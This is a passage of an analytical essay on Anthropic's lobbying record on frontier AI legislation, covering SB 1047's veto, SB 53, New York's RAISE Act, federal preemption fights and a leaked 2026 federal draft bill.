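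Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors is "a scary thing" for a politician considering a run for president. Newsom's spokesman rejected the idea that the governor had to be the industry's friend or its enemy, and pointed to the other AI bills Newsom had signed that month.

Newsom also had reasons of his own to veto the bill, and may simply have agreed with the donors. California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, whose earnings rise and fall with the technology industry, and the state had just gone from a large surplus to a deficit. He told an interviewer that September that California dominated the field and that he didn't want it to lose its competitiveness. According to the California Chamber, he had warned at a symposium in Berkeley earlier that year that overregulating could put the state in "a perilous position".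 He had also resisted a clampdown on self-driving trucks.

The opponents' money and the state's economic interests both favored a veto, so the veto alone can't show which mattered more. Under either explanation, Anthropic's amendments would have had little influence. The biggest companies and investors still objected to the amended bill, and their objections would have mattered to a governor who feared for the industry.

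After the veto, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, would help lead a group to develop new guardrails. Fortune (2024) reported that Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and that her startup had raised $230 million. One of the bill's sponsors called the choice ironic. Li answered that it would be ironic to write safeguards without the people building AI.

### What the polls measured

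Public hostility does not appear to explain Newsom's veto. According to Obsolete, three polls had found strong support for the bill in California by mid-August. But few voters had probably read the bill, so their answers depended on how the pollster described it.

Each side accused the other of exploiting this. Alexander wrote that opponents had released a biased poll, and he parodied its question as asking whether people supported a "HORRIBLE BILL" that would devastate innovation. Supporters then proposed writing a question with opponents. When asked the agreed question, Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25, with strong support among Democrats, Republicans and technology workers.

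A question that both sides accepted is much better evidence than one written by either side alone, although the only account of this exchange comes from Alexander and his sources. But it doesn't measure how much people cared. A voter who mildly favors a bill is unlikely to punish a governor for vetoing it, while an investor who hates it may stop giving money. To show that some people did care, more than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign the bill, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

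The polls weaken one version of the defenders' argument, that the bill needed amendments to become popular. If most Californians already favored it, any amendments it needed were to reassure a small number of powerful people.

### If Anthropic had acted differently

The best argument that Anthropic's full support from the start would have mattered is that members of Congress might have heard from a frontier lab in May or June, before they had made up their minds. By the time Amodei wrote on August 21 that companies like his could feasibly comply, Lofgren, seven of her colleagues and Pelosi had all come out against the bill, and politicians seldom reverse a public position in a week. Lofgren had warned in her letter that companies might leave California or withhold their models there, and Anthropic could have contradicted this with some authority.

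Anthropic could have endorsed the bill early and still suggested amendments. It would have lost some bargaining power, since "support if amended" works by withholding an endorsement the bill's author wants. But Wiener already had good reasons to soften the bill.

Early support from Anthropic might have improved the bill's odds noticeably, but probably not enough to make a signature likely. Newsom would still have faced opposition from Google, Meta, OpenAI, investors and members of California's congressional delegation. He vetoed the bill even though Musk and two of the world's most famous AI researchers supported it.

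If Anthropic had sent no letters, the bill would probably still have reached Newsom, with a text somewhere between the July and August versions, because others also advocated several of the changes. Opponents could have said that no frontier lab except Musk's had spoken favorably of it. Newsom would have found his veto slightly easier to justify, and supporters who wanted stronger enforcement would have had one fewer company to blame.

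Explicitly asking Newsom in August to sign the bill would have been the simplest change for Anthropic to make. It would also have added the least new information, since Newsom already had the company's assessment of the bill's costs and benefits.

Days before the veto, Newsom said that SB 1047 was one of those rare bills where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was", which suggests that late persuasion could have made a difference. If he was being serious, a phone call from Amodei in late September might have influenced him more than anything in the August letter. But he may only have been describing how hard both sides had lobbied him, and Politico called the veto one of his least surprising moves of the year.

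### What would settle the question

The people who know most have said little in public. Newsom's staff could say when he decided and whether Anthropic's letter came up. If he had made up his mind before August 15, the amendments did not change his decision, and a request for his signature would have failed too. If he was still undecided in late September, Anthropic's reluctance to ask for his signature looks more likely to have hurt the bill's chances. His term ends in January 2027, after which former aides may feel freer to talk.

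The sponsors and Wiener's office could say whether the governor's staff asked for particular changes over the summer, and which amendments Wiener would have made without the July letter. If the staff asked him to remove the new division or the early fines, that would be strong evidence for Anthropic's defenders, because the company's demands would have matched the governor's.

Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, presumably knows whether it would have released the July text. The Assembly's vote counters would know how many members were undecided before and after the amendments. If the committee would have held the bill, or if eight or more members decided to vote for it because of the changes, then SB 1047 needed the concessions to reach Newsom, who vetoed it.

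## Principle or commercial interest, judged by later bills

The 2024 letters can't show why Anthropic wanted a weaker SB 1047, but the two usual explanations predict different behavior afterward. If the company sincerely thought AI safety was too immature for detailed rules, it would likely have backed bills structured like its own proposal and accepted stricter ones as practice matured. Amodei's August letter suggested that practice might mature in as little as two to three years, or between August 2026 and August 2027. If Anthropic was protecting its profits, it would likely have kept asking for weaker rules.

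### SB 53 and the July list

After the veto, Newsom's working group on frontier models recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener turned parts of its June 2025 report into a new bill, SB 53. One of the group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later joined Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

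SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The table compares Anthropic's July 2024 requests for SB 1047 with the September 5, 2025 text of SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed three days later.

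| Subject | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 53, September 5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published plans | Companies write, publish and follow a plan; the state doesn't set the contents | The same for large developers; the plan must cover listed topics, but the state sets no standard |
| Penalties | Before harm, only for failing to write, publish or follow a plan, for false statements, or for imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million, including for breaking a company's own plan; no harm needed |
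| Reporting deadline | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Contractors | No whistleblower protection | No whistleblower protection; it covers only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Audits | No request | None |
| Regulator | No new office; an existing agency can raise the computing threshold | No new office; the emergency services agency receives reports, and only the legislature can change the thresholds |
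| Liability | The quality of the plan counts in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care | No provision |

SB 53 is close to Anthropic's July proposal without the liability, which the company had called the core of that proposal. SB 53 lets the state fine a lab for breaking its promises, but this gives the lab a reason to promise less. The fines are also small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would pay at most 0.2 percent of it.

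Under SB 53, the lab whose plan has no test for biological misuse would have to explain publicly how it assesses catastrophic risks, so outsiders could notice the gap. The state couldn't fine the lab for a poor plan if it described the plan honestly and followed it. If terrorists then used the lab's model to make a pathogen, the victims could still sue for negligence, but SB 53 wouldn't help them.

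Anthropic didn't ask for a liability clause when it endorsed the bill. It named three areas for improvement: the computing threshold, which might miss some powerful models; the amount of detail developers publish about their tests and safeguards; and regulators' ability to update the rules. It may have thought a liability clause would stop the bill from passing, or that ordinary negligence law was enough, but it gave neither reason. Liability was the part of its July 2024 proposal that would have cost it most after a disaster, and giving it up makes it harder to argue that Anthropic believed in the proposal as a whole.

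Other parts of the endorsement support the opposite conclusion. In 2024 Anthropic wanted less precise descriptions of tests and an agency that could only remove models from the law's scope. By 2025 it wanted more detail and regulators with more freedom to change the rules. It also praised protection for employees who report a specific and substantial danger even if nobody has broken the law, which it had tried to remove from SB 1047.

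Late amendments had weakened SB 53 considerably. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower section and made companies' assessments of internally used models confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objected that fewer people could qualify as whistleblowers.

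It would be unfair to blame Anthropic for all of this, because the committee's staff wrote that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns" and listed Anthropic as a supporter. Still, the company endorsed the bill after the cuts, and its statement didn't object to any of them.

Amodei gave his account in a long post on X in December 2026, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) published in Chinese translation. He wrote that Anthropic had drafted a stronger version of SB 53, that this draft became one of the sources for the bill, and that Wiener then had to compromise to keep at least one other large AI company neutral. He didn't name the company or publish the draft, so readers can't check whether the draft included audits or liability.

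Companies that write their own plans can also weaken them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify a material change to its plan within 30 days, but the state can't reject the change.

### Jack Clark, Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It was tougher than the final version of SB 53. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and prohibited the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

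Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, criticized the bill on X that month. Among other complaints, he wrote that the state could apparently impose multimillion-dollar fines for "minor, technical violations" and that this was "a real risk to smaller companies". Alex Bores, the Assembly member who had written the bill with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, replied that parts of Clark's thread were "misleading and/or inflammatory". He pointed out that the bill applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing. He added that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations, and that the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents required only a short initial report and matched a rule that financial firms already followed.

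Bores had the stronger argument about small companies. Most readers wouldn't take "smaller companies" to include a startup that has spent $100 million on computing, even if it is small next to Google. A year earlier, Anthropic had based its own proposal for California on the same $100 million figure and said that any company able to train such a model could bear the burden of a safety plan. Clark's complaint about the size of the fines was more reasonable, since the text set only a maximum and left the amount to a court. Mikhail Samin, in his 2025 attack on Anthropic, called Clark's statement a lie. It was certainly misleading, but Clark may have been careless about which companies count as small.

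Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced the $100 million test with SB 53's $500 million revenue test, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. But New York kept the 72-hour deadline, created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and required companies to describe their safety measures "in detail".

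Anthropic supported the result. Its head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, said that the California and New York laws should inspire Congress to build on them. The company had preferred the weaker version of the act, as the commercial explanation predicts. But that version included a 72-hour deadline and a new oversight office, and Anthropic had asked California to remove both from SB 1047. It wouldn't have supported them in December 2025 if it had been treating its July 2024 list as a fixed set of corporate demands.

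### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. This was close to ideal for a company that wanted as little regulation as possible, because there was no federal AI safety law. Amodei opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* essay that June. He thought ten years was far too blunt because AI could change the world fundamentally within two, and he warned that the ban would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

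Amodei's alternative to the moratorium was a federal requirement that frontier developers publish their safety policies and test results. He also wanted state laws to concentrate on transparency, and was willing to let a federal standard eventually replace them. Samin correctly objected that this excluded the mandatory audits Amodei had recommended to the Senate in 2023. Transparency rules would also have required little change from Anthropic, which already published most of what they would cover. But commercial interest doesn't explain the essay as a whole very well, because a company that wanted no rules would have benefited from keeping quiet about the moratorium.

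Samin alleged, without naming a source, that in December 2024 Clark had privately pushed Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, toward preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. One reader replied that the claim was impossible to judge without knowing what Obernolte already thought, since he might have raised the idea himself. Anthropic had never hidden its preference for federal rules over state ones, so a conversation about preemption wouldn't be surprising. It would be surprising if Clark had proposed canceling state laws with nothing to replace them, but Samin didn't say whether he had.

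In June 2026, Anthropic told Congress not to block state regulation without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

In February 2026 Anthropic also said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The group's opponent was Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network's first announced target was Bores, who was running for Congress. In his December post, Amodei described funding the network's opponents as part of a mostly defensive effort to stop the worst attempts at preemption.

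Campaign money is better evidence that a company supports regulation than a statement is, because it costs something and makes enemies, but it doesn't show which rules the company wants. Anthropic could have been paying to protect the possibility of regulation in general, or just the light regulation it had already adapted to.

### Stricter rules, about on schedule

In June 2026, nearly 22 months after the August letter, Anthropic published a policy proposal called the Advanced AI Framework. Anthropic had previously asked mostly for transparency, but the proposal called for mandatory testing and audits, and Amodei said governments should be able to block dangerous systems (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous' AI systems*). The proposal is the best evidence for the principled explanation, because Anthropic asked for stricter rules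 slightly earlier than it had forecast in 2024.

The change also suited the company better than it would have in 2024. Anthropic had become one of the richest developers in the world, and rules that require expensive testing are easier for a rich company to meet than for a rival trying to catch up. A forecast can't rule out this motive, but it makes it harder to argue that Anthropic invented its principles afterward to fit its interests.

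Anthropic also broke with other large companies over some state bills. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported on a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Amodei lists Massachusetts with Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana as states where Anthropic promoted bills stronger than SB 53, and says the company played a key part in passing an even stronger law in Illinois. This is Amodei's own account of Anthropic's influence, but the split over Massachusetts was public and concerned the kind of outside checking that had been removed from SB 53.

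Amodei's list of places that went further than SB 53 leaves out California, and his post doesn't mention two bills introduced there in 2025 that dealt with outside checks on AI. AB 1405 would have had AI auditors register with the state. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, much as Clark and Gillian Hadfield had proposed in their paper on regulatory markets. Anthropic could easily have shown that its August 2024 interest in private regulators was serious by backing SB 813.

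### The leaked federal draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarized the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the labs periodically and report any such risk within 72 hours. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The draft would also have preempted some state AI laws.

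The draft's imminence condition was almost unchanged from July 2024, when Anthropic had been willing to let California sue before harm occurred if a catastrophe was imminent. If evaluators found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen and that its safeguards were easy to defeat, but there was no known plan for an attack, the danger would be foreseeable. A lab's lawyers could still argue that it wasn't imminent until someone attempted an attack. On this point the draft was narrower than the amended SB 1047, which allowed injunctions without imminent danger.

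The draft added regular outside evaluation, which Anthropic hadn't proposed in 2024. This was a step toward stricter rules, but a much smaller one than the company's public statements in June had suggested.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Obernolte and the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Hashim thought the draft read as if Anthropic's business interests had won. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as a company with a reputation for promoting safety that was now on the defensive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported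 that Anthropic said within days that it would revise the text.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people take a circulated bill to be what its backers are asking for, so a weak draft becomes the starting point for negotiation. He concluded that Anthropic was roughly content with a compromise that he would reject even on good terms.

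Amodei conceded more in December, when he took responsibility for two mistakes: the company had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and the preemption language was too broad. He said he hadn't read the draft, because it wasn't a serious push to pass a law, and that it wasn't even meant as a first draft of what Congress should enact. His account is hard to reconcile with what an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico when the story broke, which was that the bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

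The draft matters for judging 2024 because Anthropic didn't write it for the public. If the company's private requests were much weaker than its public ones, that would support the old rumor that it lobbied differently out of public view. The draft gives that rumor some support on blocking dangerous models and on preemption. Amodei insists that the company asks for the same things everywhere, and the draft did follow the June framework in requiring outside evaluation. His explanation, that the document was rushed and he didn't check it, is plausible but reflects badly on a company that treats AI law as part of its mission.

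The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the Center for AI Safety organized a statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

Amodei's December post also made commitments that people can check. He said Anthropic would support laws that require tests, audits, internal risk assessments, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and waiting periods to slow AI systems that help build their successors, and that allow unsafe models to be delayed or stopped. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. A waiting period would be expensive for Anthropic, although a rule that slowed every lab equally might also protect its lead.

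He warned readers not to assume that the stricter-sounding rule is always stricter. He argued that an agency free to block any release may approve too much because nobody forces it to be rigorous, while an agency that has to justify its decisions to a court will prepare more carefully. He gave no example of such an agency, and the limits he supported would also restrict the government's power over his own company. Still, his position had changed since August 2024, when he called the Attorney General's power to ask a judge for an injunction a possible source of overreach. By 2026 he was recommending courts as a way to make regulators do their job properly.

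### What Amodei says he was doing in 2024

The same post contains his fullest account of SB 1047. He wrote that the bill could never have become law in its original form, because Newsom would almost certainly have vetoed it unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and all of them hated it. Anthropic, which then had about 500 employees, didn't count as large. For several weeks he spent hours a day on the bill. He read it repeatedly, asked other companies about their concerns, studied how other industries are regulated, sketched several alternative designs, and wrote most of the July letter himself.

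According to Amodei, Anthropic then tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition, and nearly succeeded. The other companies decided even the amended bill was too strict, and he thought any further concessions would make the bill not worth supporting. So Anthropic published what he calls a cautious letter of support, and he phoned Newsom to repeat the company's position. He doesn't say when he called or whether he asked the governor to sign.

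Anthropic presented the objections in its July letter as its own. If this version is right, though, and Amodei was also looking for a text that Google or Meta could tolerate, some of the requests may have reflected those companies' concerns more than his. Critics who treat the requests as a record of what Anthropic wanted and defenders who treat them as a statement of principle could both be reading too much into them.

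It also fits poorly with the opponents' public objections, which were mostly to state regulation itself or to the liability that Anthropic wanted to keep. Amodei was in the negotiations and may know of offers that never became public, but he is also defending his own decisions two years later.

Amodei wrote that an unnamed investor made extreme threats in 2024 to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright, which it didn't do. If confirmed, this account would strongly support the view that Anthropic acted on principle.

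### Amazon and the know-your-customer rule

Samin made the most specific allegation of commercial influence. He wrote that Amazon had significantly affected Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047, and that Anthropic opposed the know-your-customer (KYC) rule because of Amazon. He cited no document or named witness for this.

The motive is easy to see. Amazon runs the world's biggest cloud business, so it would have had to comply with the rule. By March 2024 it had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which trained its models on Amazon's machines. Google, another investor in Anthropic, also rents out computing power. Anthropic mainly bought computing power, so the paperwork would have fallen on its suppliers.

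Anthropic's official reason was weak. It asked legislators to delete the rule on the grounds that it duplicated federal requirements, but no equivalent federal rule was in force. The Commerce Department had proposed one in January 2024, which would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained powerful models. California's rule also covered American customers. The department hadn't finalized its proposal when Anthropic wrote in July, or when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal's AI provisions in January 2025.

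A poor reason invites suspicion that the real one was different. The Amazon allegation fits, but so do less serious explanations. In mid-2024 many people expected the federal rule to take effect, and Anthropic may have described a proposal as if it were already law. Or if, as Amodei's account suggests, he was asking companies what bothered them about the bill, an investor that ran data centers could have raised KYC without giving Anthropic any orders.

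Any influence Amazon had was limited, since the legislature kept the KYC rule and Anthropic still told Newsom that the bill was probably worth having. SB 53 had no KYC rule for cloud providers, so Anthropic's endorsement of it is not evidence of whether the company would have accepted one.

### Pressure from the staff

Samin's other claim about motive, which also rests on unnamed sources, is that Anthropic behaved better than its competitors only because its employees insisted.

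This is easier to believe because Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, signed the September 2024 statement supporting SB 1047. Other evidence counts against it. Someone who replied to Samin's essay observed that most of the safety-minded people at Anthropic are busy with their own jobs and don't spend much time thinking about state legislation. Amodei says he ran the effort on SB 1047 personally. He would be unlikely to admit acting under pressure, but his description of weeks spent on the text is detailed, and former colleagues could contradict it if it were false.

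The later record doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities. Employees who pushed their leaders toward the August letter could also have pushed them toward the June 2026 framework. Staff pressure would also be partly a commercial matter for Anthropic, since it competes for researchers who could work elsewhere, and many of them chose it because they believed it took the danger more seriously.
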